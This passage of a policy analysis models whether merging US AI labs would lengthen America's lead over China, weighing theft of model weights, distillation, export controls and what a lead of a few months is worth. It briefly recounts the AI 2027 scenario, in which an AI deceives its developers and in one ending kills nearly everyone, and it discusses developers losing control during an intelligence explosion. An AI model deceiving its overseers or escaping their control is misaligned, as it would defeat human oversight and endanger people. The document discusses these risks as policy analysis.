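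**(1 − p) × L + p × x₀**

If China stole the model, the American project could keep a lead of some months, because China would need time to get the model running and the project would make further progress in the meantime. China would also have fewer chips to run copies on. The calculations here assume that x₀ is 2.

| Chance of theft | Expected lead if L = 7 | Expected lead if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
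| 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 5.75 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 3.25 | 4 |

If L is 7 months, cutting the chance of theft from 0.5 to 0.25 adds 1.25 months to the expected lead without making the American project any faster. If the chance of theft stays at 0.5, a merger that added three months to L would add only 1.5 months to the expected lead, because theft would erase the gain half the time.

Better security could therefore justify a merger that slowed the United States down. If L fell from 7 to 6 but the chance of theft fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the expected lead would rise from 4.5 months to 5. Conversely, if L rose to 10 but the chance of theft rose to 0.7, the expected lead would fall slightly, to 4.4 months.

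With L at 7 and an even chance of theft, the average US lead is 4.5 months, but the actual lead would be either seven months or two. The United States might need to prepare for a lead of two months.

### Is one project safer than several?

A merger would leave fewer security systems that could fail. If China can steal from any of several companies, it may only need to breach the least secure one. Suppose three companies have equally advanced models, and each has an independent 20% chance of having its model weights stolen. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A single project with the same security would have a 20% chance, so it would be safer unless the merger itself raised that chance above 49%.

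Real thefts wouldn't be independent, because the same attacker would exploit similar weaknesses at each company. The companies also wouldn't be equally advanced. A thief who took the second company's model would get one about two months behind the best, so the United States would keep more of its lead. For both reasons, having several projects seems less dangerous than the 49% figure implies.

A unified project could spend more on security than any one company, and would probably get more help from the intelligence agencies. It would also have less reason to accept weak security. *America's Superintelligence Project* quotes a former OpenAI researcher who guessed that the company's leaders understood the risk of spying but feared that stricter security would make them fall behind. Merging the American companies would remove the fear of falling behind each other, though not the fear of falling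 behind China.

Hadshar and Davidson, however, argue in the Forethought note that a single project would attract more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. The project might also be larger than the companies it replaced.

A reader challenged this in the comments on their note, arguing that one project should be easier to defend than three with the same total staff and money, because its security team would have only one set of software to check. The reply was that the total might grow. Three companies with 100 staff each have 300 people, but a government determined to beat China might build a project with 1,000, and every extra person or building is another possible weakness.

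The reader also doubted that early attacks would do much harm, since early models are not very dangerous and soon go out of date. The reply conceded part of this, but said that strong security might still not be in place by the time models became dangerous. The formula for the expected lead partly supports the reader, because stealing an early model removes little of the final lead unless the thief keeps access and takes later models too.

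Their last disagreement was about China's motives. One side argued that better security makes theft harder, which should discourage China along with everyone else. The other replied that China is more capable than other thieves and has more to gain, and that a merger could make theft more attractive if it lowered China's chances of developing AGI itself. This implies that a merger would do more to keep AI away from terrorists or small states than to protect the US lead over China.

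*America's Superintelligence Project* claims that the chance of theft is already well above even. It cites former lab insiders who said that state-backed hackers regularly stole leading models' weights, and concludes that the United States has no lead to lose until it secures the labs. In the formula, p would be close to 1 and x₀ close to 0. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews, but outsiders cannot check the claim because many sources are anonymous and parts of the text are redacted.

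The behaviour of Chinese companies suggests that they are not routinely working from stolen frontier models. If they regularly received the newest American weights, they would be unlikely to remain seven months behind or go to great lengths to imitate American models from outside. Still, Chinese intelligence may have stolen weights and not shared them, or China may lack the chips to make full use of them.

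Even if the claim is right, a merger alone would not solve the problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a national project built from existing parts would inherit their weaknesses. It also warns that a secure data centre takes years to build and that security can't be added at the end. The unified project would have to move into new facilities, which would lengthen the disruption, or accept the old risks while it waited for those facilities.

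Strict security also slows research. The AI Futures Project thinks many researchers would quit if the government isolated them on a military base and banned their phones. *America's Superintelligence Project* says a large share of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, and treats this as a spying risk. A unified project that excluded these researchers would lose many experienced people.

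The government could also protect several companies without merging them, by setting a high security standard and helping them all meet it. This would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of good security, since every American company would have to meet the same standard. A secure merged project should therefore be compared with several companies under strict rules. A merger might well halve the chance of theft compared with today's companies, but it might not reduce it at all compared with well-regulated ones. The later calculations use the halving, worth 1.25 months, as the favourable case for a merger.

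### Stolen weights, leaked ideas and copied outputs

China can learn from American AI without stealing weights, for example through leaked research ideas. A leaked idea is worth less than a finished model, because whoever learns it must still supply the chips and do the training. A merger would stop American companies from poaching each other's staff and might bring secrecy rules that reduced publication, but it would do little about ideas that others can work out by studying a released model.

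Chinese developers also distil American models. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs they train on. According to Brookings, it has named three labs, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns. As evidence, Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's AI labs depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a way for labs to avoid building their own supply of training data.

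How much distillation contributes to Chinese progress is uncertain. Anthropic believes the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and China's evasion of chip controls, but gives no separate figure for distillation. Brookings thinks distillation probably explains only part of that progress, because it has technical limits and Chinese labs have published real innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

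A merger would affect distillation mainly through what the unified project chose to sell. If it kept its best models for its own staff and the government, Chinese developers would have no outputs to copy, but the project would give up the revenue from those models and American businesses would lose access to them. If it kept selling them, Chinese developers could still try to copy them, as they do with today's companies' models. However, a developer that Anthropic blocks today can turn to OpenAI or Google, while one blocked by the unified project would have no other American frontier model to copy. Separate companies could get some of the same protection by sharing information about suspicious accounts, which Anthropic wants the government to make easier.

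The seven-month lead already reflects leaked ideas and distillation, because Chinese companies were using both when analysts measured it. Including them in p as well would count them twice. If a merger cut off both, L would gradually increase as Chinese developers had to find more improvements themselves. Nobody has estimated that increase separately, so the later calculations leave it out and may slightly understate the lead of a project that kept its best models private.

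## The net change in the US lead

If AGI is two years away when the merger begins, the unified project would probably lead China by about as much as the separate companies would. In the most favourable two-year case, the lead grows by four months, but the loss of independent attempts and a Chinese response could cancel that gain. If AGI is a year away or less, the merger leaves the lead unchanged or shortens it.

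### Putting the parts together

Without a merger, the leading US company reaches AGI after D months and China after D + 7. With one, the unified project arrives after T months, as worked out in the section on the costs of merging. Suppose China responds by working sC times as fast from month r onwards. It then has D + 7 − r months of work left, so it reaches AGI at:

**r + (D + 7 − r)/sC**

The new lead is this date minus T.

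Suppose a merger starts 24 months before the US would otherwise reach AGI, and the merged project works at half the old speed for six months and 1.5 times the old speed after that. It does three months' worth of work in the first six months and the remaining 21 months' worth in 14, so it reaches AGI in month 20. If China starts working 1.3 times as fast in month 6, when it has 25 months of work left, it finishes 19.2 months later, in month 25.2. The US lead is then 5.2 months, 1.8 less than the 7 months it would have been without the merger.

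The other cases use the same disruption, and s is 1.5 unless the table gives another value.

| Case | US arrives | China arrives | Lead | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI 24 months away, no Chinese response | 20 | 31 | 11 | +4 |
| Same, but s = 1.25 | 22.8 | 31 | 8.2 | +1.2 |
| AGI 12 months away | 12 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| AGI 6 months away | 8 | 13 | 5 | −2 |
| AGI 24 months away, China 1.3 times faster from month 6 | 20 | 25.2 | 5.2 | −1.8 |
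| AGI 24 months away, three months lost with the independent attempts | 23 | 31 | 8 | +1 |
| Same, and China gains two months by merging too | 23 | 29 | 6 | −1 |

Only the seven-month baseline rests on measurements. The disruption, the speed factors and China's response are all assumptions.

### What decides the sign

If China doesn't respond, the change in the US lead doesn't depend on how large the lead is now. It equals D − T, or D/3 − 4 months when s = 1.5. A government that spends a year deciding whether to merge the companies therefore gives up four months of the possible gain. The next table shows how far away AGI has to be for the merger to break even as the delays add up.

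| Costs counted | Break-even distance, s = 1.25 | Break-even distance, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 18 months | 12 months |
| Disruption and lost variety | 33 months | 21 months |
| Disruption, lost variety and a Chinese merger | 43 months | 27 months |

The middle row may overstate how much lead a late merger would lose by having only one attempt. It uses three months, the estimated loss when AGI is two years away, but the companies' arrival dates would be less spread out if AGI were closer. If the loss shrank in proportion to the time left until AGI, the break-even point at s = 1.5 would be about 19 months instead of 21.

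If AGI is five years away, the formula gives a gain of 16 months before subtracting lost variety, but only if the unified project stays 1.5 times as fast for more than three years. If the extra speed instead fades and leaves a fixed head start, the gain is three months however long the race lasts, and lost variety cancels it. The case for an early merger therefore depends on whether more compute makes research permanently faster, which nobody knows.

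China's response matters about as much as the distance. In the first case in the table, a Chinese speed-up of 19% from month 6 cancels the four-month gain. China would need a speed-up of only 15% if it responded on the day the merger began, and 27% if it took a year. If lost variety reduces the gain to one month, a speed-up of about 4% from month 6 cancels it.

The earlier estimate that a merger would gain China two months corresponds to a speed-up of 9%, and the high estimate of five months to 25%. A Chinese merger alone would therefore probably not produce the 30% speed-up, though China might get there if it also lifted its limits on imported chips. But China might have merged its projects anyway. With the illustrative odds used earlier, the expected loss to the US lead from a Chinese merger is only 0.6 months. The net result for the US is then a gain of about half a month at s = 1.5 and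 a loss of more than two months at s = 1.25.

How well the government carries out the merger can matter more than any of this. If the disruption lasted a year instead of six months, the four-month gain in the first case would disappear. If staff worked at 80% of normal speed during the merger instead of 50%, the gain would rise to a little over five months. This fits a remark in Forethought's note that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement seems far larger than the difference between the two arrangements.

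### How theft changes the ranking

The formula for the expected lead accounts for the chance that China steals the finished model, so a slower project can have a longer expected lead than faster ones. The table applies the formula to four of these outcomes, again assuming that the US keeps a two-month lead after a theft.

| Arrangement | Lead without theft | Expected lead, 50% chance of theft | Expected lead, 25% chance of theft |
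|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 7 | 4.5 | 5.75 |
| Merger 24 months before AGI, variety lost | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Same, and China merges too | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Merger 6 months before AGI | 5 | 3.5 | 4.25 |

Suppose a merger cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 25%. Even if China merges its own projects in response, the merged US project would have an expected lead of 5 months, compared with 4.5 for today's companies, although its lead without theft would be a month shorter. At that 25% risk, any merged project whose lead without theft exceeded 5.3 months would have a longer expected lead than today's companies. If the merger instead attracted more determined attacks and raised the chance of theft to 60%, even a project with an eight-month lead without theft would have a slightly shorter expected lead than the companies have now.

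Security changes which arrangement would lead China by more only if one is more secure than the other. If the government could protect several companies as effectively as one project, theft would shrink the difference between the two leads, but the faster arrangement would still have the larger one.

### Published judgements

Hadshar and Davidson similarly guessed, without numbers, that a merger would not much improve the American chance of getting to AGI first. In their Forethought note, they write that they would change their minds if China lacked the compute to speed up much, or if the American merger went surprisingly efficiently. In the model, these conditions correspond to an sC close to 1 and a small d, which together produce its most favourable results. Hadshar and Davidson add that good security might be possible for one project but not for several, which would favour merging even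 if it made the United States no faster.

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States cannot keep its lead without a state project, mostly because he expects China to steal American algorithms. In the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on China, he expects that within a few years those algorithms will be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. Suppose private companies have a seven-month lead and face a 90% chance of theft, and that theft eliminates the lead. Their expected lead is then 0.7 months. A merged project with a five-month lead and a 50% chance of theft would have an expected lead of 2.5 months. On those assumptions, almost any merger that improves security is worth having, even if it goes badly.

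The disagreement is therefore largely about whether private companies can be made secure. Aschenbrenner doubts they can be. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, though they say they are not security experts. Neither side has tested its view against a determined state attacker.

Aschenbrenner also thought China had a reasonable chance of making AI chips at large scale within a few years, using an older production process that he considered good enough. That is unlikely given the earlier forecasts, which put Huawei's output at a few per cent of Nvidia's. He pointed to China's ability to build power stations as well, which is an advantage but doesn't help much without the chips.

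Aschenbrenner's account of the Manhattan Project in *Situational Awareness* gives a reason to doubt that a merger would start in time. He writes that an American committee ignored a British report on the feasibility of a bomb for months in 1941, and that the physicist Leo Szilard believed official sluggishness had delayed the work by at least a year. He expects the government to be just as late with AGI. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that, by 21 May 2026, the labs had not merged, the government had not used its emergency production powers for such a project, and export controls had loosened, though some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines had not yet passed. Assuming AGI arrives on the same date regardless, each month of delay makes a merger less useful.

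### The merger in *AI 2027*

The most detailed published account of such a merger is fiction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, which is about six months behind in mid-2026. China then brings its researchers together over a year, and in February 2027 it steals OpenBrain's best model. In the "slowdown" ending, one of two, OpenBrain finds that its newest AI has been deceiving its staff, shuts it down and uses a weaker one instead.

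The government merges the companies in November 2027 to protect what is left of the US lead. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry in the national interest, to close the AGI projects of the five trailing companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, a pooling factor of 2.5. By December the two countries still have AIs of similar ability, because OpenBrain used its lead time to build the safer design. But OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, and by February 2028 it is slowly pulling ahead. Its AI speeds up AI research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's.

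Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario shows a gain from a very late merger because it leaves out most of what makes mergers slow. The rival companies' leaders agree to the merger, accept token payments for their chips and don't sue, and the scenario describes no months of disruption. AIs do all the research by then, so OpenBrain mainly needs the other companies' chips and has little use for their staff except in safety work. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028, five months after the merger. If the merger had caused the six months of half-speed work assumed here, OpenBrain would have reached superintelligence later than if it had never merged.

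In the story, American cyberattacks also help the US lead by slowing DeepCent by about 25% in December and 40% by February. If China worked at three quarters of its normal speed from month 6 of a 24-month race, the US lead would grow by more than eight months, twice the best result for a merger in the table. Separate companies would benefit from this as much as a merged project would. The calculation leaves out Chinese retaliation and the risk of war, and in the story each country's defences also slow its own work.

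The American lead is larger in the other ending, in which OpenBrain doesn't slow down and the government doesn't merge the companies. OpenBrain's AI is far beyond human ability in early 2028, while DeepCent's is only mildly superhuman. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of merging, since the endings also differ in whether OpenBrain slows down. *AI 2027*'s summary presents the merger as giving OpenBrain more resources while outside researchers are joining to make its AI safe. The merger helps rebuild a lead that the company has already used up.

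### Lengthening the lead without a merger

Better security for several companies is the simplest alternative in this model. If it halved the chance of theft, an equally secure merger that gains one month would have an expected lead only three quarters of a month longer than the separate companies' lead. Security rules would slow the companies' research somewhat, but they would also slow a unified project. In *AI 2027*, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team right after the theft, nine months before the merger.

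Export controls could do more, because they act on China's compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in total compute at about ten to one, and equates that with a lead of one to two years. It also reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026:

| Policy | New American compute as a multiple of new Chinese compute |
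|---|---|
| Controls in force, no smuggling | 31 |
| Controls in force, smuggling continues | 10 |
| US companies sell advanced chips to China | About 2 |

Ending smuggling would triple the ratio without a merger, which is nearly as much as a merger's pooling factor of 3.5. Tripling the ratio would add about five and a half months to the US lead under the head-start formula, with effective compute growing twelvefold a year. Scaling from the measured lead instead, so that a tenfold advantage is worth seven months, gives about three and a half months. By the same two methods, a fall in the ratio from 10:1 to 2:1 would shorten the lead by between five and eight months, more than the best two-year merger in the table would add. These are long-run figures, because the projections count new chips and China would keep the ones it has.

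Anthropic thinks tighter controls and less copying could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is 5 to 17 months longer than the present one. The company shows no calculation, but it cites a study's estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. An 11-fold advantage corresponds to a lead of about 12 months under the effective-compute formula, or 21 months if China benefits from extra compute only through scale. So the claimed range is roughly what one would expect if China had to make all its own discoveries.

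That condition is hard to meet, because Astral Codex Ten itself says that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen, and Chinese companies could still read American papers and study released products. Stricter controls and less copying would probably lengthen the lead, but the top of the range looks optimistic. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy, but its other evidence is harder to dismiss, since executives at leading Chinese labs say publicly that a lack of compute holds them back.

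A government could both tighten controls and merge the companies. If China doesn't respond, the merger adds the same number of months whether the lead is long or short. But a government that wants a longer lead could start with the controls, which don't risk slowing its own companies for half a year.

### The case against relying on chip controls

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in 2025, argues that export controls have failed at their main purpose, because DeepSeek still produced advanced models in late 2024 and early 2025, after American restrictions began in October 2022. The essay also describes harms that are not captured by measuring the US lead in months. China responded by banning exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, and chipmakers and their suppliers lost revenue that would have paid for research. Those losses are part of the disruption,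 which the essay puts at hundreds of billions of dollars. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to AGI with chips made in Taiwan, that belief might lead it to move against the island. The dispute has also made it harder for the two governments to agree on safety rules.

The lead's history gives this some support. The lead has averaged about seven months since 2023, with no clear upward trend, even though the controls have been in force throughout. Supporters of the controls reply that chips got past them. Astral Codex Ten says the agency responsible for stopping smuggling has only about $50 million a year for its work on chips, and Anthropic points to a criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers. The seven-month average fits both views, because nobody knows how far ahead the United States would be without controls, or with ones that worked.

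Controls might also push China to make its own chips sooner, though Astral Codex Ten argues that China already wants to be self-sufficient and would develop its own chips even while buying American ones. Beijing's limits on H200 imports support this view. Astral Codex Ten expects China to need about a decade to catch up in chip production. If so, controls would help most in a race that ends within a few years, when a merger would have the least time to help. In a longer race, the US advantage in compute could disappear before anyone reached AGI.

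## What a lead of a few months is worth

By the earlier estimates, a merger would lengthen or shorten the US lead over China by a few months. How much that matters depends on how fast AI is improving when the leader reaches AGI, and on what the leader can do before its rival catches up.

### From months to capability

Suppose China follows the same path of progress as the United States, L months behind. The delay never changes, but the gap in capability at any moment is whatever progress the United States made in the last L months. If AI is improving *v* times as fast as it does today, then, in months of progress at today's speed:

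**capability gap = L × v**

If AI-run research moved ten times as fast as research does today, a seven-month lead would be worth 70 months of progress at today's pace, or almost six years. That is roughly the gap between GPT-3, the best language model in late 2020, and the best models of late 2026.

| US lead | Today's speed | Twice as fast | 4 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
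| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 28 | 70 |
| 11 months | 11 | 22 | 44 | 110 |

A lead takes time to grow this large. Suppose the American project reaches the point where research becomes ten times faster, and China is seven months short of that point. Three months later, the Americans have done 30 months' worth of work and China still has four months to go, so the gap is 34 months' worth of work. It reaches 70 only four months after that, when China gets to the same point and speeds up too.

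China might not speed up as much, since it has fewer chips to run AI researchers on. If its research became only seven times faster, it would need ten months to do the work that took the Americans seven, and the delay would grow from seven months to ten. Copying American work would shorten the delay.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Nobody has measured a speed-up close to tenfold. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. In a paper that month, Cunningham and others described the feedback loops in which AI helps build better AI as strengthening but not yet self-sustaining. If AI's help still makes progress less than twice as fast, a seven-month lead is worth less than 14 months of progress without that help.

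But L depends on the speed of progress at the time of AGI, which many researchers expect to be much higher. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson estimated that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, explains that this would cut the time software improvements take to double effective compute from about six months to one or two.

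Faster progress in algorithms does not speed up the supply of chips. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, as assumed earlier, then speeding up algorithmic progress three to six times would make effective compute grow only 1.9 to 3.2 times faster. A seven-month lead would then be worth 13 to 22 months of progress at today's speed. For effective compute to grow ten times faster without faster growth in chips, algorithms would have to improve about 21 times as fast as they do now.

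Forecasts of tenfold acceleration mostly concern technology in general. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow AI down. It also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of the participants thought it at least as likely as not that technology would be advancing more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are opinions about a situation nobody has seen, and AI researchers may overrate AI's effects on other fields.

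Research on software gives some support for a multiplier of two or three, while ten is possible but speculative. With a multiplier of two or three, a seven-month lead at AGI would be like a lead of one to two years today.

### When a gap becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. He compares how far apart in time the leading projects are with how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

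To gauge how far apart rivals might be, Bostrom looked at past races between states. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States and a hydrogen bomb nine months after. The United States put a satellite into orbit just under four months after the Soviet Union did. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, a project with any of these leads would finish the transition before its rival began. If the transition takes many years, several projects will go through it at once and none is likely to dominate. If it takes months, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

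The present US lead of seven months falls in this uncertain range. On Bostrom's argument, lengthening it to 11 months would matter only if the transition took between seven and 11 months. If the transition were shorter, the United States would win the race anyway, and if it were longer, China would begin its own transition before the American one ended.

Finishing the transition first may not be enough for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it more plausible that dominance requires a large gap, such as being at level 30 when the rival is at level 15. They say people who want to race seem to imagine instead a particular level of AI that defeats every level below it, even the one just below. If each level takes six months at today's speed, the present seven-month lead is worth about one level. It would be worth almost 12 if progress were ten times faster, still short of the 15-level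 gap in their example.

They also argue that the leader could lose its advantage in an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system quickly builds a better one. A state has the advantage only while it controls the AI, and the faster the AI improves, the more likely its developers are to lose control. A fast explosion therefore makes winning worth less to the country that comes first, though it is no less dangerous for the country that comes second.

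### Leads that grow and leads that fade

The lag between the two countries has stayed roughly constant so far. Sytsma models whether an early lead in AGI would instead widen into permanent economic dominance, without conquest or sabotage. The model starts with a period of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in which the leader has an advantage over the follower. After that, copying and investment help the follower catch up, while wider use of AI gives the leader more data and income with which to improve further.

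When chips don't limit the use of AI and investment adjusts quickly, the lead can grow without limit in the model if:

**β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z**

Here β is how strongly using AI improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases use. The rates at which the follower would close the gaps in technology and in use are λₓ and λ_z, written here as positive numbers. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, β and ρ are both 0.9 and the follower closes each gap at a rate of 0.2 a year, which on its own would halve the gap in about three and a half years. The lead grows because βρ is 0.81, far more than λₓλ_z, which is 0.04. In another illustration, called the "scaling wall", β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both catch-up rates are 0.25. The lead fades because βρ is 0.005, less than λₓλ_z, which is 0.0625.

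Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on how strong the feedback is, not on how many months long the lead is at the start. If the lead does grow, a longer one becomes too large to close sooner. Sytsma finds that a follower gets much better results by acting while the gap is still small.

A shortage of chips limits how widely the leader can use its AI at first. But if the leader uses its extra income to add capacity faster than the follower can, the shortage then keeps the follower behind.

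The model also allows for AI that improves itself, which would widen the technology gap even if AI were not used more widely. Sytsma sets the upper limit for this effect from Eth and Davidson's estimates, assuming that half of software progress matters for the economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up to itself. At that limit, the gap would double about every 17 months, which is fast for an economy but slow compared with a lead of seven months, so a rival would have time to respond.

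These results show what is possible but not how likely it is. Sytsma says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent, so he runs the model over the whole range from 0 to 1. He also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, that it works reliably and that nobody loses control of it.

### Does centralising development decide the outcome?

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) is the RAND study that puts the most weight on centralisation. It presents eight scenarios, written after a review of earlier research and interviews with 26 AI researchers and foreign-policy experts, and concludes that the degree of centralisation is "perhaps the most crucial factor" in AGI development.

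| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues call a scenario "centralised" when a single actor leads the world, and that actor can be China or, in The AGI Coup, the AI systems themselves. Their study is therefore not about whether American companies should merge, though people who favour a national project could easily cite it in support. A merger would not produce centralisation in this sense unless it also left China far behind, and several American companies could stay well ahead of everyone else. In The New '90s, the scenario in which America succeeds, US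 companies work closely with a government that directly controls development, but the scenario doesn't mention a merger.

The lead in The New '90s is also longer than today's. Other countries create AGI more than a year after the United States and take years longer to put it to use. Pavel and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including export controls and strict cybersecurity at American labs. Even the most favourable two-year merger in the earlier calculations produces a lead of 11 months, slightly shorter than the one in this scenario.

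The table also shows that centralisation doesn't determine who benefits, since each column contains both good and bad results for the United States. In the Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario, a large American lead causes the disaster, because China sees the lead growing and takes radical action to reverse it, perhaps by moving against Taiwan. The study covers extreme outcomes by design and gives no probabilities, so it is more useful for listing what might happen than for judging how much centralisation matters.

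### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. That lead was seven times as long as its present lead in AI, but it did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union. Soviet-backed governments took over much of eastern Europe in those years, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, more than a year before it tested its own bomb.

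This was partly because the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, too few to be sure of defeating a country the size of the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of western Europe in the meantime. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war so soon after the last one. In 1946 they proposed putting atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet government rejected it.

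In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks supporters of a race to AGI what the United States would do if it got AGI a year or two before China. It could hack or bomb the Chinese programme, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs, share the technology, or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth until China catches up. Gwern wants supporters to choose one and explain why a government would really do it. He compares this lead to the American nuclear monopoly. The mathematician John von Neumann's idea of attacking Moscow immediately could at least in theory have preserved that monopoly, Gwern writes, but it was never going to happen.

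Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), an unfinished research note, suggests that if an intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project might quickly automate almost the whole economy, build its own army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It might also get its way through strategy and persuasion alone. The note describes these possibilities as speculative and dependent on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how much the project can do without outsiders. Other countries could prevent them by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips until they get the model weights.

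AGI might be easier to turn into power than a small stock of atomic bombs was. Unlike bombs, it could help make more of itself, by designing its successors and the factories to supply them. It could also give a government options short of mass killing, which American leaders in 1948 mostly lacked. But Gwern's question is still a serious problem for anyone who highly values a few extra months, because a leader with no plan it is willing to carry out in seven months is unlikely to have one for 11.

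### Factories, weapons and institutions

Software can change in days, but most of the things that make a country powerful take much longer to change. Sytsma cites construction times of two and a half to six and a half years for chip factories and 15 months to five and a half years for data centres. If the United States started building a data centre on the day it reached AGI and finished it in 15 months, China would reach AGI eight months before it opened. AGI could shorten construction, but builders would still need permits, machines and concrete.

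The same problem applies to weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a view, based on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's research on earlier technologies, that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. Better AI would not produce these quickly while robotics lagged behind. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

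Nuclear weapons make dominance harder still. A country that wanted to impose its will on China would have to be confident of stopping Chinese retaliation. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a perfect missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures to these methods. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and mention a comparison with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But they think the real question is whether people would still control the AI.

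Institutions may be the slowest part of turning AGI into power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". To gain wealth or influence, a country with AGI would need to use it for particular valuable tasks, and more cheaply than the alternatives, which sometimes might not work at all. CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first. If Americans would do this, they should expect China to do the same to them.

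Given these limits, a lead of a few months would probably matter most where software can act directly, as in cyberattacks, intelligence work and AI research itself. A government could disrupt a rival's data centres, for example, long before it could build a new air force. The limits would weaken if an explosion continued for years and the leader stopped its rivals from catching up. In that case, the leader's use of software in the first months could decide who built the factories later.

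### Using the lead to slow down

A leader can also use its lead to make AI safer. Each month it stops advancing while China continues shortens its lead by a month, so a seven-month lead allows at most seven months of extra safety work before China catches up. This limit doesn't depend on how fast AI is improving, but the value of those months might. If AI systems could do trustworthy safety research ten times as fast as people, they could do almost six years' worth of human research in seven months.

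Supporters of rapid development say that an early pause would achieve little, because safety researchers learn most from the most capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing leaves less time to prepare for each new level of capability and draws staff away from safety. Both points favour building up a lead and using it to pause once dangerous models exist, provided the leader really does stop.

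A merger could make it easier to pause even if it didn't extend the lead over China. An American company that paused for more than two months now would probably fall behind another American company, while a unified project could pause for up to seven months before anyone overtook it. But the government could give several companies the same freedom by making them all pause together, though CAISI or another body would have to check that they did.

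A longer lead can also make both sides less inclined to race. The leader has less reason to cut corners when its rival is far behind, and the follower may decide that it cannot win. But the follower may instead try harder or turn to sabotage if it thinks losing would be fatal. Which happens depends largely on what each side believes is at stake. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, racing is no longer the better choice in every case if the value of winning alone drops from 4 points to 3 and the value of a race between both countries drops from 2 to 1. A country that expects its rival to hold back then does equally well either way. If it expects its rival to race, racing still gives it 1 point instead of 0.

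*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants discussed how the US government should respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting benefit to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. A project created to beat China would be likely to attract and promote people who believe this.

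Such a project might therefore be harder to pause, however long its lead. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason, and almost nobody else did. Gwern thinks the project's leaders should have asked then why they were still racing.

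In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether OpenBrain should stop using its deceptive AI when China is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee decides that the lead is too small to stop, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee has the same lead and chooses to stop. The two endings illustrate that a lead makes a pause possible, but somebody still has to choose to pause. A committee that won't give up any of a two-month lead might be just as reluctant to give up part of a seven-month one.

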